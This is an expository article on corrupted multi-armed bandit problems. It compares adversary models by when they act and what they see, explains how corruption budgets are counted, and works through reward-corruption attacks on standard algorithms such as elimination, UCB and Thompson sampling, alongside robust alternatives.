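# What the adversary sees and when it acts in corrupted bandit problems

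## What is a corrupted bandit problem?

In a multi-armed bandit problem, a learner, usually an algorithm, faces K options whose average payoffs it does not know. In each of T rounds, it picks one option and receives a reward, but does not learn what rewards the other options would have given. The options are called arms, after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, trace the problem to Thompson's work on clinical trials, in which each arm is a treatment and each round is a patient. A corrupted bandit problem adds an adversary that falsifies some of the rewards before the learner sees them, within a limited budget.

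In web advertising, for example, a site shows one ad to each visitor. The ads are the arms, and the reward is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) sets out the basic model, in which every arm has a fixed reward distribution and each play draws independently from it. Suppose that visitors click on ad A with probability 0.6 and on ad B with probability 0.5. (Real click rates are far lower, but these keep the arithmetic simple.) The gap of an arm, written Δ, is the best arm's mean reward minus that arm's, so ad B has a gap of 0.1.

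Always playing the arm with the best record can fail even without an adversary. In an example from Foster and Rakhlin, one arm always pays 1/2 and the other pays 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise. The learner tries each arm once and then plays whichever has the higher average. With probability 1/4, the better arm pays 0 on its only trial, its average stays at 0, and the learner never returns to it. A sound algorithm therefore has to play arms that look worse in some rounds, and the algorithms below differ mainly in how they allocate those rounds.

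The usual score is regret, meaning what the learner lost by not always playing the best arm. Each round adds the gap of the arm played:

regret = Δ(a₁) + Δ(a₂) + … + Δ(a_T),

where a_t is the arm in round t. Showing ad B a thousand times costs 100 clicks on average. Showing ad A costs nothing, even when the visitor happens not to click. Many papers call this quantity pseudo-regret, because it uses mean rewards and leaves out the luck of individual draws.

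### The adversary and its budget

Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, introduced the corrupted version, with click fraud as a leading example. Bots can click on an ad to make it look popular, or run searches that trigger a rival's ad without clicking on it, so that the rival's click rate appears to collapse. Advertising platforms regularly deal with similar fraud. Google's *We protect you from invalid activity and advertising fraud* mentions botnets, and advertisers who click on ads to waste their competitors' budgets. According to Google's *Invalid clicks*, the company filters out the invalid clicks it detects and credits advertisers for those it finds after billing, which implies that some get through at first.

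A round of the corrupted problem contains these events:

1. The environment produces a reward for each arm, the clean reward.
2. The adversary may replace it with another value between 0 and 1.
3. The learner sees the resulting value for the arm it picked, the observed reward, and nothing else.

The list does not specify when the learner picks its arm. In the model of Lykouris and colleagues, the learner picks after the adversary acts. In *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024), the learner picks first, and the adversary sees the choice before acting.

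The budget caps the total size of the changes over all rounds. Turning a click into a non-click, or the reverse, adds 1 to this total. Papers differ on whether to count changes to arms the learner did not pick, but both ways of counting give the same result in the example below. A budget as large as T would let the adversary rewrite everything, so the interesting budgets are much smaller than T.

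Regret counts clean rewards unless stated otherwise. Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, argue that rewards from corruption don't matter in cases like click fraud, because the platform wants to do well with its genuine visitors. Some papers count observed rewards instead. For multi-armed bandits, the two kinds of regret differ by at most a constant times the corruption budget, and Ito (2021), in *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems*, gives the constant as 2.

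### Three kinds of algorithm

Two of the three kinds use confidence intervals. Without corruption, an arm's average reward after n plays is very likely to lie within √(2 log T / n) of its true mean, where log is the natural logarithm. Slivkins calls this distance the confidence radius. With a million rounds, the radius is about 0.53 after 100 plays and 0.053 after 10,000.

Upper confidence bound (UCB) rules are optimistic. The learner tries each arm once, then always plays the arm with the highest index, which is the arm's average plus its radius. An arm can have a high index because its average is good, in which case playing it is probably right, or because it has had few plays, in which case playing it shrinks the radius and corrects the index. Slivkins shows that, as long as the intervals hold, the learner picks an arm of gap Δ only while Δ is at most twice that arm's radius. The learner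 therefore plays the arm at most about 8 log T/Δ² times. Each play adds Δ to the regret, so the arm adds at most about 8 log T/Δ in total.

Elimination uses the same intervals to decide which arms to drop. The learner plays all surviving arms in turn and permanently drops an arm when the top of its interval falls below the bottom of another's. If the gaps are large enough for the number of rounds, one arm eventually remains. Slivkins calls the method successive elimination, and Lykouris and colleagues call it active arm elimination. Its regret is of the same order as that of UCB.

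EXP3, the randomised exponential-weights algorithm, does without fixed reward distributions altogether. In Foster and Rakhlin's presentation an opponent may fix the rewards in advance at any values between 0 and 1, and regret compares the learner with the best single arm in hindsight. The learner keeps a sampling distribution over the arms, uniform at the start, and repeats four steps:

1. Draw an arm from the sampling distribution.
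2. Convert its reward into a loss, one minus the reward.
3. Divide that loss by the probability with which the arm was due to come up, and take the result as the arm's estimated loss. Every other arm gets an estimate of zero.
4. Multiply each arm's probability by exp(−η × estimated loss), where η is a small learning rate, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1.

The division in step 3, called importance weighting, compensates for the rounds in which the learner didn't observe the arm's loss. If an arm is drawn with probability 0.2 and its loss is 1, the estimate is 5 when the arm is drawn and 0 otherwise, so it averages 1, the correct value. The estimates are noisy for rarely drawn arms, because they are usually 0 but occasionally very large.

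Papers state the resulting guarantees in O notation. Regret is O(log T/Δ) if it is at most some constant times log T/Δ, with the same constant for every T and Δ. Ω notation expresses lower bounds in the same way. Both leave out the constant, such as the 8 in the UCB calculation, and keep the terms that determine how the bound grows.

Without corruption, each suboptimal arm with gap Δ adds O(log T/Δ) to the regret of UCB and elimination. This bound grows as the gap shrinks, but each pull of an arm with a tiny gap adds little regret. Slivkins therefore splits the arms at a threshold ε. Arms with gaps below ε add at most εT in total, and each of the others adds O(log T/ε). The best choice of ε gives a bound of O(√(KT log T)) for any gaps. EXP3 has a bound of O(√(KT log K)). Foster and Rakhlin note that every algorithm has regret of order √(KT) on some instance, so these worst-case bounds can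 be improved by at most logarithmic factors.

The difference between the two orders grows with T. Going from a million rounds to a hundred million multiplies √T by ten but raises log T by only a third. A learner that treats all rewards as potentially hostile gives up this advantage, and Lykouris and colleagues wanted to keep it while tolerating some corruption.

### How early corruption defeats elimination

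Suppose a learner runs elimination on the same two ads for a million rounds. It alternates between A and B until their average rewards differ by more than two confidence radii, then drops the one with the lower average. To simplify the arithmetic, we assume that each ad's average clean reward exactly equals its true mean.

Without corruption, the learner needs to show each ad about 11,050 times (8 log T/0.1²) to tell them apart. It then stops showing B, having lost about 1,105 clicks.

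Now suppose the adversary erases every click on A, starting in the first round. A's observed average is 0 and B's is 0.5. This difference is five times the true one and favors the wrong ad, so the learner needs only 8 log T/0.5² = 32 log T showings of each ad, or 443, before it drops A. By then the adversary has erased about 0.6 × 443 ≈ 266 clicks and can stop. The learner shows B for the remaining 999,114 rounds. The rewards in those rounds are genuine, but they come only from B, so the learner can't find out from them that A is better.

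| Rounds | Adversary | Ad dropped | Showings of each ad before that | Clicks erased | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | none | B | 11,053 | 0 | about 1,105 |
| 1 million | erases clicks on A | A | 443 | about 266 | about 99,956 |
| 1 billion | none | B | 16,579 | 0 | about 1,658 |
| 1 billion | erases clicks on A | A | 664 | about 398 | about 100 million |

The adversary alters about 19 log T rewards, and the regret is about T/10. With a thousand times as many rounds, the adversary alters 50% more rewards, and the regret grows a thousandfold. Lykouris and colleagues point out that, in general, corrupting the first O(log T) steps is enough to make an elimination algorithm permanently discard the best arm. An adversary that also adds fake clicks to B makes this happen sooner, after 111 showings of each ad and about 122 altered rewards.

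UCB never formally drops an arm, but it does no better with these numbers. If the adversary erases every click on A, then A's index is just its confidence radius, which is below 0.5 after 111 showings. B's index stays at or above its true mean of 0.5 as long as B's confidence interval holds. So the learner stops showing A, after the adversary has erased about 67 clicks. Foster and Rakhlin's greedy learner got stuck because of one unlucky draw. Confidence intervals protect against such draws, but their width accounts only for chance, not for clicks erased by an adversary.

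No algorithm can guarantee regret below the order of the adversary's budget. Lykouris and colleagues show this with two arms whose gap is 1 and an adversary that makes them look identical until its budget runs out. Each such round uses 1 unit of the budget, and the learner, who can only guess, loses 1/2 on average. In the million-round example, elimination lost more than 370 times the budget. Robust algorithms get much closer to the limit. The best bounds listed for the multi-armed case in *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Corruption-tolerant Framework for Stochastic Bandits* (Hu and Chen, 2025) are of order log T/Δ per suboptimal arm, plus the budget.

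Those bounds assume that the adversary must choose its changes before the learner draws an arm. This would not have hindered the adversary in the two-ad example, because elimination alternates between the ads on a fixed schedule, so anyone who knows the algorithm knows which ad comes next. A learner that picks at random keeps the adversary from knowing this, but only if the adversary must act before the draw. The harm an adversary can do therefore depends on what it knows when it makes a change, as well as on the size of its budget.

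## What can the adversary know when it makes its change?

Depending on the model, the adversary must commit to its changes before the first round or before each draw, or it can wait until the learner has drawn an arm.

### Three orders of play

An oblivious adversary commits before the first round:

1. Before play, the adversary fixes how it will alter the reward of every arm in every round.
2. In each round, the learner computes its sampling distribution and draws an arm.
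3. The environment produces that arm's clean reward.
4. The learner sees this reward after the alteration fixed for that arm and round.

This order fits faults that don't depend on the learner, such as a tracking script that misses clicks on certain nights because it is down for maintenance. It also fits one of the milder examples in Lykouris and colleagues, in which building work next door makes a restaurant less attractive for a while, regardless of which restaurants the platform recommends.

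A weak adversary reacts to past play, but commits before the current draw:

1. The learner computes its sampling distribution.
2. The environment produces a clean reward for every arm.
3. The adversary knows the past rounds, and may know the sampling distribution and the clean rewards. It sets an observed reward for every arm.
4. The learner draws an arm and sees the observed reward of that arm.

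Click fraud fits here if the operator must send each bot before the platform draws an ad for it. The operator can watch which ads have appeared so far and send more bots when that seems useful, but it pays for each visit even if the ad it wants to harm is not shown.

A strong adversary moves last:

1. The learner computes its sampling distribution and draws an arm.
2. The environment produces that arm's clean reward.
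3. The adversary sees the arm, and usually the clean reward, and sets the observed reward.
4. The learner sees the observed reward.

*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) describes how an adversary could see both the chosen arm and its clean reward before making its change. Large recommendation systems select arms, collect rewards and update the algorithm in separate places. The adversary can tamper with the data when the system joins the reward to the record of the chosen arm, or when it sends the joined record to the learning module.

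The timing of the adversary's change matters only because it affects what the adversary can see. An adversary that changes the rewards after the learner pulls the arms, without access to the record of arms, gains nothing from acting late unless it can infer the arm from the reward.

### What the adversary sees in four papers

The order of moves leaves several things open, and papers tend to bundle them under one adjective. An adversary may or may not know:

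- the learner's past actions
- the algorithm that the learner runs
- the current sampling distribution
- the clean rewards of all arms in this round
- the arm that the learner has drawn
- the noise in that arm's reward, meaning the difference between the reward and its mean.

Lykouris and colleagues let the adversary see everything that exists before the learner draws its arm: past choices and rewards, the current sampling distribution, and the clean reward of every arm in the current round. Gupta and colleagues allow the same information but don't mention the sampling distribution. The omission makes no difference because their guarantee holds against every adversary whose changes do not depend on the current choice, including those designed with knowledge of the algorithm, which can compute the sampling distribution from past play. Similarly, any guarantee against all adversaries of a given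 type covers those that know the learner's algorithm.

*Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (Di and Gu, 2026) studies linear bandits, in which each action is a vector and its mean reward is a linear function of that vector. The adversary sees the drawn action and its uncorrupted reward, including the noise, before it chooses the corruption. It also chooses the true mean rewards at the start of each round, so it can find the noise by subtracting the action's mean reward from the uncorrupted reward.

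The attacker in Jun and colleagues' paper sees the drawn arm and its clean reward in the current round and all earlier ones. It does not know the arms' mean rewards, so it cannot tell how much of a reward is noise. One algorithm it attacks is ε-greedy, which in round t picks a random arm with probability ε_t and otherwise picks the arm with the best average reward so far. The attacker does not know ε_t.

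Jun and colleagues have a reason to give the attacker little knowledge. They want to show that an attack works, and the result is more worrying if the attacker needs to know little. If the attacker knew the arms' mean rewards, it could lower every other arm's mean below that of the arm it wants to promote, and there would be little to prove. Researchers who want to prove an algorithm robust have the opposite incentive, so they give the adversary as much knowledge as the proof allows.

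| Information | Lykouris and colleagues | Gupta and colleagues | Jun and colleagues | Di and Gu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past actions | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Learner's algorithm | implied | implied | yes, but not ε_t | implied |
| Current sampling distribution | yes | implied | not for ε-greedy | implied |
| Clean rewards of all arms | yes | yes | drawn arm only | means of all arms |
| Drawn arm | no | no | yes | yes |
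| Noise of the drawn arm | within the clean rewards | within the clean rewards | mixed with the mean | yes |

### What the papers call these adversaries

The word "weak" has two meanings in this literature, so a reader has to check the protocol behind any theorem about weak adversaries. Wang and colleagues distinguish weak, medium and strong adversaries, and their weak adversary is the oblivious one. *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2024) uses "weak" for an adversary that reacts to past play but commits before the draw. *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Du and Jamieson, 2021) uses the word in the same way, and also calls this adversary "non-cheated". The learner in that paper follows a policy through several steps, so the adversary commits before it sees the policy. *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption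 Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Dann and Zimmert, 2021) calls the same kind of adversary "adaptive".

Wang and colleagues also link their terms to older ones from the theory of online algorithms. *On the Power of Randomization in Online Algorithms* (Ben-David, Borodin and colleagues, 1994) defines oblivious, adaptive online and adaptive offline adversaries, and Borodin and El-Yaniv's textbook treats adversaries in the same framework.

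| Source | Commits before play | Commits before the draw | Acts after the draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | weak | medium; "corruption" | strong; "attack" |
| Borodin and El-Yaniv, as Wang and colleagues match the terms | oblivious | adaptive-online | adaptive-offline |
| Liu and colleagues | no name | weak | strong |
| Chen and colleagues | no name | weak; non-cheated | stronger; cheated |
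| Wei and colleagues | no name | adaptive | not considered |

The older terms match only loosely. Ben-David and colleagues study games in which an adversary issues requests one at a time, for instance for pages of computer memory, and an algorithm answers each request without knowing the next. The score compares the algorithm's cost with the adversary's cost of serving the same requests. Both adaptive adversaries, online and offline, choose each request after seeing the algorithm's answers to the earlier ones, so they have the same information when they choose. But the online adversary must serve each request immediately, before the algorithm does, while the offline adversary can wait until the end and serve the whole sequence at the lowest possible cost.

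The offline adversary therefore sees the algorithm's answers before it chooses its own, which is probably why the name came to be used for adversaries that act after the draw. Ben-David and colleagues also proved that randomness does not help against it. If a randomised algorithm achieves a performance guarantee against every adaptive offline adversary, a deterministic algorithm achieves it too.

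### Two ways to count the corruption

Bandit papers also differ in how the adversary pays. Let ε_t(a) be the change that the adversary plans for arm a in round t, and let a_t be the arm that the learner draws. The two main totals are

C∞ = max_a |ε₁(a)| + max_a |ε₂(a)| + … + max_a |ε_T(a)|,

C = |ε₁(a₁)| + |ε₂(a₂)| + … + |ε_T(a_T)|.

C∞ is the sum over all rounds of the largest change planned for any arm, while C counts only the change to the arm the learner chose in each round.

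Suppose the learner shows ad A with probability 0.1 and ad B with probability 0.9 in each of 1,000 rounds. The adversary plans to lower A's mean reward from 0.6 to 0.4 in every round and leave B alone. C∞ counts this change in all 1,000 rounds, so it is 0.2 × 1,000 = 200. The learner shows A in only about 100 rounds, and C counts the change only in those, so it is about 20. The learner sees the same rewards whichever count is used.

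The letters, like the names, vary between papers. Lykouris and colleagues write C for the quantity defined here as C∞, as do Gupta and colleagues. Wang and colleagues write C′ for that quantity and use C for the total over chosen arms.

Both totals can be random. C depends on the learner's draws even if the adversary fixed its whole plan in advance, and C∞ also varies when the plan responds to past play. Lykouris and colleagues require the total to stay within the budget on every possible course of play. Gupta and colleagues let the total vary and state their bound in terms of its realized value.

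Papers usually limit each change to about 1, the width of the reward range. Wei and colleagues explain why this limit loses little generality. If a reward lies outside the range that clean rewards and ordinary noise could plausibly produce, the learner can attribute it to corruption and move it back to the edge of that range, so a huge change has no more effect than a moderate one.

Liu and colleagues list several other totals, used in work on linear bandits, that give more weight to large changes. One is T times the largest change planned for any arm in any round, and another is the square root of T times the sum of the squared changes. If the adversary makes a single change of size 1 in 10,000 rounds, C∞ is 1, the first of these totals is 10,000, and the second is 100. A bound with a smaller factor can therefore be worse if it multiplies a larger total.

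### Why acting late is the same as paying less

Liu and colleagues show that the difference between weak and strong adversaries can be treated entirely as a difference between C∞ and C. For every strong adversary, there is an equivalent one that commits to its changes before the learner draws an arm, with only the change to the chosen arm counted as corruption.

Take a strong adversary that decides from the history H of all earlier rounds and the arm a_t. Its behaviour is a rule, ε(H, a_t). At the start of round t the history is settled, and only the arm is missing. The adversary can therefore work out its response to every possible arm and write the answers in a list:

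ε_t(a) = ε(H, a) for every arm a.

Suppose the adversary submits this list before the draw and does nothing else in that round. When the learner draws a_t, the list gives the change ε_t(a_t) = ε(H, a_t), which is the change the strong adversary would have made. The learner sees the same reward, so the next round starts from the same history. The same argument applies to every later round, so the two adversaries produce the same play. If only the change to the drawn arm counts toward the corruption total of the adversary that submits the list, the two totals are also equal.

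Conversely, a strong adversary can follow any list written before the draw by waiting to see which arm is drawn and then applying that arm's entry. The argument also holds for an adversary that makes random choices, as long as it makes them before the draw and treats the results as part of the history.

In the example with two ads, the strong adversary lowers the reward by 0.2 if A comes up and does nothing if B does, so its list has the entries −0.2 for A and 0 for B. A weak adversary can write the same list, but its corruption counts as 0.2 in every round. In the timing version of the model, this is because it must choose the size of its change before it knows the arm, and so must allow for the largest entry. The strong adversary's corruption counts as 0.2 only in the rounds when A appears, about one in ten.

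This also explains why the bots' operator counts as a weak adversary, even though a bot sees which ad appears and can be programmed to click on B and ignore A. The operator is weak because it pays for the visit whichever ad comes up. If it paid only for the visits in which the bot changed something, C would be the right total and the operator would count as strong.

### When the adversary also sees the noise

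The proof assumes that everything the adversary responds to, apart from the arm, is fixed before the draw. This is true in Liu and colleagues' model, where the observed reward is the clean mean plus ε_t(a_t) plus zero-mean noise, and the list ε_t depends only on the history. In Di and Gu's model, the adversary also responds to the noise. Its rule has the form c(H, a, x), where x is the clean reward that the action produced. In a strong protocol, x does not exist until after the draw, so the adversary cannot write down a single number for each arm.

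Even with clicks, the size of the adversary's change can depend on the visitor. To make ad A look worthless, the adversary erases a click if there is one and otherwise does nothing. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) has a similar set-up, in which a strong adversary sees a yes-or-no label before deciding whether to flip it.

The equivalence still holds if the environment produces a clean reward for every arm at the start of the round, as in the weak protocol, and shows all of them to the adversary. The adversary can then evaluate its rule for each arm with that arm's clean reward, which again gives one number per arm. The learner has not seen the clean rewards, so its draw does not depend on them, and the drawn arm's reward has the same distribution as if the environment had produced it after the draw. The play and the amount spent therefore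 have the same distribution as before.

A strong adversary that sees the noise is equivalent to an early mover that sees the clean rewards of all arms, if only the early mover's changes to the chosen arm count toward its corruption budget. The early movers in the work of Lykouris and colleagues and of Gupta and colleagues already see these rewards, so they differ from the strong adversary only in which changes count toward the budget.

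We can also do without the extra information, but the match is then looser. In *Efficient and Optimal Policy Gradient Algorithm for Corrupted Multi-armed Bandits*, Liu, Wang and Fang (2025) let the adversary change the mean of an arm's reward distribution instead of the reward itself. They point out that any rule for altering rewards, even a random one, turns the original distribution into another one. A change that depends on the noise can therefore be split into its average, given the history and the arm, and a remainder that averages zero. The average goes into the list, and the remainder counts as additional noise.

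If 60% of visitors click on A, an adversary that erases every click lowers A's mean by 0.6, so the list's entry for A is −0.6. The real adversary changes the reward by 1 when a visitor clicks and by 0 when one doesn't, while the list changes it by 0.6 each time A is shown. The total changes are equal on average, at 60 per 100 showings, but will differ somewhat in a particular run. If the adversary adds clicks for some visitors and erases them for others, the changes partly cancel in the average, so the list's total is smaller than the real adversary's.

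On average, the list's total is no larger than the real total, because the size of an average change cannot exceed the average size of the changes. In a single run, the list's total is, with high probability, at most twice the real total plus a logarithmic term, by a standard concentration inequality. The noise also grows, but only by a constant factor if the original noise and the changes are bounded. So a high-probability guarantee that grows linearly with C also holds against an adversary that sees the noise, with larger constants and an extra logarithmic term.

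### Which guarantees carry over

The change to the chosen arm is never larger than the largest change planned for any arm, so C ≤ C∞. If an algorithm's regret is at most f(C), where f is an increasing function, it is also at most f(C∞). A guarantee against strong adversaries therefore also holds against weak adversaries, with C∞ in place of C. If the algorithm needs to know the budget in advance, it can use an upper bound on C∞, which is also an upper bound on C.

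The converse is false. In the example with 1,000 rounds, a guarantee that limits the damage to C∞ limits it to 200. The strong adversary can make the same changes with a budget of about 20, but the guarantee doesn't limit the damage to 20. A better proof could not close this gap in general. According to Wang and colleagues, algorithms that know the budget can limit the extra regret from a weak adversary to the order of C∞, but a strong adversary can force regret of order KC on any algorithm, where K is the number of arms. If we could always replace C∞ with C in a guarantee, these two results would contradict each other when K is large.

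Lower bounds carry over in the opposite direction, from weak adversaries to strong ones. A weak adversary that keeps C∞ within some budget also keeps C within it, so a strong adversary with that budget can do at least as much damage. But an attack that works for a strong adversary may require far more corruption than a weak adversary's budget allows.

How much more corruption a weak adversary needs depends on whether the learner randomises. The attacks of Jun and colleagues promote an inferior arm by lowering rewards only when the learner pulls one of the others. Against both UCB and ε-greedy with a suitably shrinking ε_t, the total corruption grows only about as fast as log T. UCB picks its next arm by a fixed rule, so a weak adversary that knows the history can work out which arm is next. It can then change only that arm's reward, which makes C∞ equal to C, and carry out the attack with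 the same total corruption.

Against ε-greedy, a weak adversary does not know in which rounds the learner will try one of the other arms. To copy the attack exactly, it would have to plan a change for those arms in every round, and C∞ would grow in proportion to T.

An oblivious adversary cannot copy even the attack on UCB in this way, because UCB's choices in a stochastic bandit depend on clean rewards that the environment has yet to produce. An adversary can therefore predict those choices only one round at a time. Ben-David and colleagues note that adaptive adversaries have no advantage over oblivious ones against a deterministic algorithm, but their reasoning requires the algorithm's answers to be predictable from the start.

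## Does it matter whether the corruption is fixed in advance or reacts to past play?

A weak adversary can adjust its corruptions as the learner's estimates change, while an oblivious adversary must fix a single plan before play begins. This difference has little effect on the best achievable regret in multi-armed bandits with fixed clean means. It matters more when the true rewards depend on the learner's past actions.

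### What an adversary gains by watching

In the example with two ads, elimination dropped the better ad, A, after about 443 showings of each, by which time the adversary had erased about 266 clicks. That calculation left out chance. The clicks on B vary, so the learner drops A earlier in some runs than in others. A weak adversary stops as soon as A is gone, but an oblivious adversary has to choose its stopping point in advance, so it needs a margin. If it plans to erase every click in A's first 550 turns, the learner drops A in about 99% of runs. This plan removes about 330 clicks, roughly a quarter more than the 266 in the original calculation.

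An oblivious adversary can easily plan its changes against elimination because elimination alternates between the ads. If the learner's choices depend on the rewards, the adversary doesn't know when A will appear, so it has to plan changes for many rounds in which the learner shows B. C∞ counts all of these changes. A weak adversary can avoid some of them by changing A's rewards less when A's average is already low and more after A has had a lucky run.

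### The amount of corruption becomes random

Because a weak adversary reacts to past play, C∞ can vary with the learner's own random draws. Gupta and colleagues use its realized value in their bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is at most of the order of

K·C∞ + the sum over suboptimal arms of (log T/Δ) × log(K log T/δ).

Suppose the adversary changes nothing in 99 runs out of 100 and makes changes totalling 10,000 in the remaining run. In the model of Lykouris and colleagues, the budget has to cover every possible run, so it would be 10,000. In the bound of Gupta and colleagues, the corruption term is zero in the 99 untouched runs. To bound expected regret, they set δ = 1/T, so the bound fails with probability at most 1/T. Regret never exceeds T, so these failures add at most 1 to expected regret. The corruption term in the bound on expected regret is K times the average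 of C∞, which is 100K here.

Using the realized value also guards against an adversary that corrupts rewards only in runs where the learner has already been unlucky and a small change can greatly increase regret. A bound relating average regret to average corruption would allow some runs with little corruption and very large regret. The high-probability bound limits such runs to a fraction δ.

### Why the regret bounds rarely change

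Regret in clean rewards compares the learner with the arm that has the highest clean mean. An adversary can't change which arm that is or its clean mean, so it doesn't matter how the adversary would have reacted if the learner had played differently.

The adversary can distort the learner's estimates, but the usual proofs hold even if it reacts to past play. They use martingale inequalities, which allow the corruption in each round to depend on everything that happened in earlier rounds, as long as it doesn't depend on the current draw.

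In the lower bound of Lykouris and colleagues, the adversary makes two arms look identical. This also doesn't require seeing the play. In a version by Gupta and colleagues, the adversary tosses a coin for each of a fixed number of early rounds and swaps the two arms' rewards in that round if the coin comes up heads. It can toss all the coins before play begins.

An oblivious adversary can therefore force regret on the order of its budget. The best bounds Hu and Chen list limit the damage from a weak adversary to the same order. Reacting to past play can reduce the budget the adversary needs by a constant factor, as in the example with 550 showings, but it can't change how the corruption term grows.

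### Attacks that never look at the play

Many standard algorithms do far worse than these bounds, even against an adversary that sees nothing of the play. Xu, Bhuvesh and Abernethy (2021), in *Observation-Free Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, describe an attack that corrupts rewards on a fixed schedule early on and then stops. The adversary needs to know the algorithm, the number of rounds and the arms' mean rewards, but not which arms the learner picks. (In a variant, it estimates the means during the attack.)

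The attack works against what they call mean-based algorithms, which meet three conditions:

- The probability of picking each arm depends only on the arms' average observed rewards and on how often the learner has pulled them.
- Raising an arm's average never makes the learner less likely to pick it.
- If an arm doesn't have the highest average, further pulls with the same average never make the learner more likely to pick it.

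For any mean-based algorithm whose regret is sublinear (grows more slowly than T) without corruption, a sublinear amount of corruption can cause linear regret on some problem. False early rewards stay in the averages permanently, and the learner then tries the better arm too rarely for genuine rewards to correct its average in time.

UCB, ε-greedy and Thompson sampling are all mean-based. Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution for each arm's mean, draws one value from each and picks the arm with the highest value. For these three algorithms, Xu and colleagues also prove that, with high probability, the adversary can make the learner choose a particular inferior arm in all but a sublinear number of rounds. They count a round as corrupted if the adversary changes any arm's reward, even if the learner doesn't pick that arm. Against UCB and Thompson sampling, the adversary corrupts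 on the order of K log T/μ² rounds, where μ is the mean reward of the arm it promotes.

Against ε-greedy with a fixed exploration rate ε, the number is of order Tε/μ + K, up to logarithmic factors. For a typical choice of ε, this grows like T^(2/3). That is more than the attacker in Jun et al. needs when it sees the arm, but far less than it would need to copy the same attack without seeing the arm.

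Xu and colleagues also simulated 50,000 rounds with two arms whose means were 0.9 and 0.8. Corrupting the first 100 rounds was enough to make UCB and Thompson sampling almost never pick the better arm afterwards. With ε-greedy, corrupting the first 300 rounds was enough to make it pick that arm only when exploring at random.

EXP3 isn't mean-based, and Xu and colleagues note that it withstands the attack because it tolerates arbitrary rewards. Gupta and colleagues' algorithm isn't mean-based either. It divides play into stretches and bases its choices in each stretch on the rewards from the previous one, so old corruption eventually drops out of its estimates.

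Gupta and colleagues show that a simpler remedy works if the learner knows that all the corruption comes at the start. The learner runs elimination and starts afresh at rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, so a wrong elimination lasts only until the next restart. But an oblivious adversary that knows the restart times can plan a new burst of corruption after each one, without seeing any of the play. A million rounds include only 20 starts, so in the two-ad example the adversary would need to erase at most about 20 × 330 = 6,600 clicks to keep the regret close to 100,000.

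### When chance decides which rewards are false

Work on a related problem also finds that extra information can be worth nothing to the adversary. In best-arm identification, the learner only has to name the best arm at the end, using as few pulls as possible. Altschuler, Brunel and Malek (2018), in *Best Arm Identification for Contaminated Bandits*, study a version in which each pull has a fixed probability ε of returning a contaminated value instead of a genuine one. The contaminated values can be arbitrarily large, which makes means useless, so the learner looks for the arm with the highest median. The paper compares three adversaries:

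- An oblivious adversary chooses the distributions of the false values in advance, without knowing the genuine rewards or which pulls chance will contaminate.
- A prescient adversary knows all the genuine rewards, past and future, and which pulls chance will contaminate. It can fit the false values to this knowledge, but it can't influence which pulls they replace.
- A malicious adversary can also link contamination to the genuine rewards, for instance by replacing mostly low ones, provided that each pull still has an overall probability ε of contamination.

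The learner needs the same number of pulls against the first two adversaries, up to small logarithmic factors. The best way for an adversary to push a median up is to insert enormous values, which it can do without knowing anything about the genuine rewards.

The malicious adversary does gain something. One of the paper's examples is a salary survey with some false answers. Suppose a department sends 1,000 answers, and the adversary replaces 100 of them with enormous salaries. If the 100 are chosen at random, about 450 of the 900 remaining genuine answers lie below the true median. The median of the whole list is then about the 500th lowest genuine answer, which is at the 56th percentile of true salaries. If the adversary instead replaces 100 answers from the lower half, 400 remain there, and the median of the list rises to the 60th percentile.

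In general, the first two adversaries can shift the median by ε/(2(1 − ε)) and the malicious one by ε, both measured as a proportion of the true distribution. The malicious shift is 2(1 − ε) times as large, which is why Altschuler and colleagues describe the malicious case as worse by at most a "factor of 2".

This factor applies to the error in the median, which no amount of data can remove. The number of pulls can grow by much more, because it scales as one over the square of the effective gap, which is the difference between two arms' medians minus the unavoidable error of each. Suppose two medians differ by 0.2, and the error per arm is 0.05 against an oblivious adversary and 0.09 against a malicious one. The effective gap falls from 0.1 to 0.02, so the learner needs about 25 times as many pulls. If the medians differed by only 0.15, the malicious adversary could make the task impossible.

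*Robust Pareto Set Identification with Contaminated Bandit Feedback* (Bozgan and Tekin, 2022) uses the same three adversaries and the same error terms for arms that produce several kinds of reward at once.

These results carry over to budgeted corruption only loosely. In their setting, the adversary corrupts a random fraction of the pulls, so it can't concentrate on the opening rounds, as the attack of Xu and colleagues does to keep its total corruption small. Gupta and colleagues also find random contamination easier to handle in their setting. If it affects each round independently with probability η, its effect is like shifting the arms' means by up to η, and the factor K in front of the corruption term disappears.

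### Where reacting to past play does matter

If the true rewards also change, the best arm can differ from run to run, and an adversary that reacts to play can use this to make average regret misleading. Suppose a learner shows ads A and B with equal probability in every round. After the first round, the adversary makes the ad just shown get no clicks for the next 1,000 rounds, and makes the other ad get a click every time it is shown. The learner earns about 500 clicks, but showing the better ad every time would have earned 1,000, so the regret is about 500 in every run.

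But each ad is the better one in only half of the runs. Always showing A would have earned 500 on average, as would always showing B. Pseudo-regret averages over runs before picking the best arm, so it is zero here. Lykouris and colleagues warn that pseudo-regret can hide large regret in some runs behind large negative regret in others. An oblivious adversary can't produce this effect, because it has to decide before play which ad will be better, and the average loss against that ad is then 500.

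Researchers therefore often want a bound that holds with high probability against adaptive adversaries. Di and Gu call such bounds "more delicate" for linear bandits, because they require controlling the variance of importance-weighted estimates. Existing methods either bias the estimates on purpose or raise the learning rate during play.

Even a high-probability bound on ordinary regret may not reflect the reward a learner loses when the adversary reacts to its play. Suppose every reward after round 1 is 0 if the learner plays A in round 1, and 1 if it plays B. If the learner starts with A, every arm gives 0 from then on, so its regret is close to zero. Starting with B would have earned it about T over T rounds.

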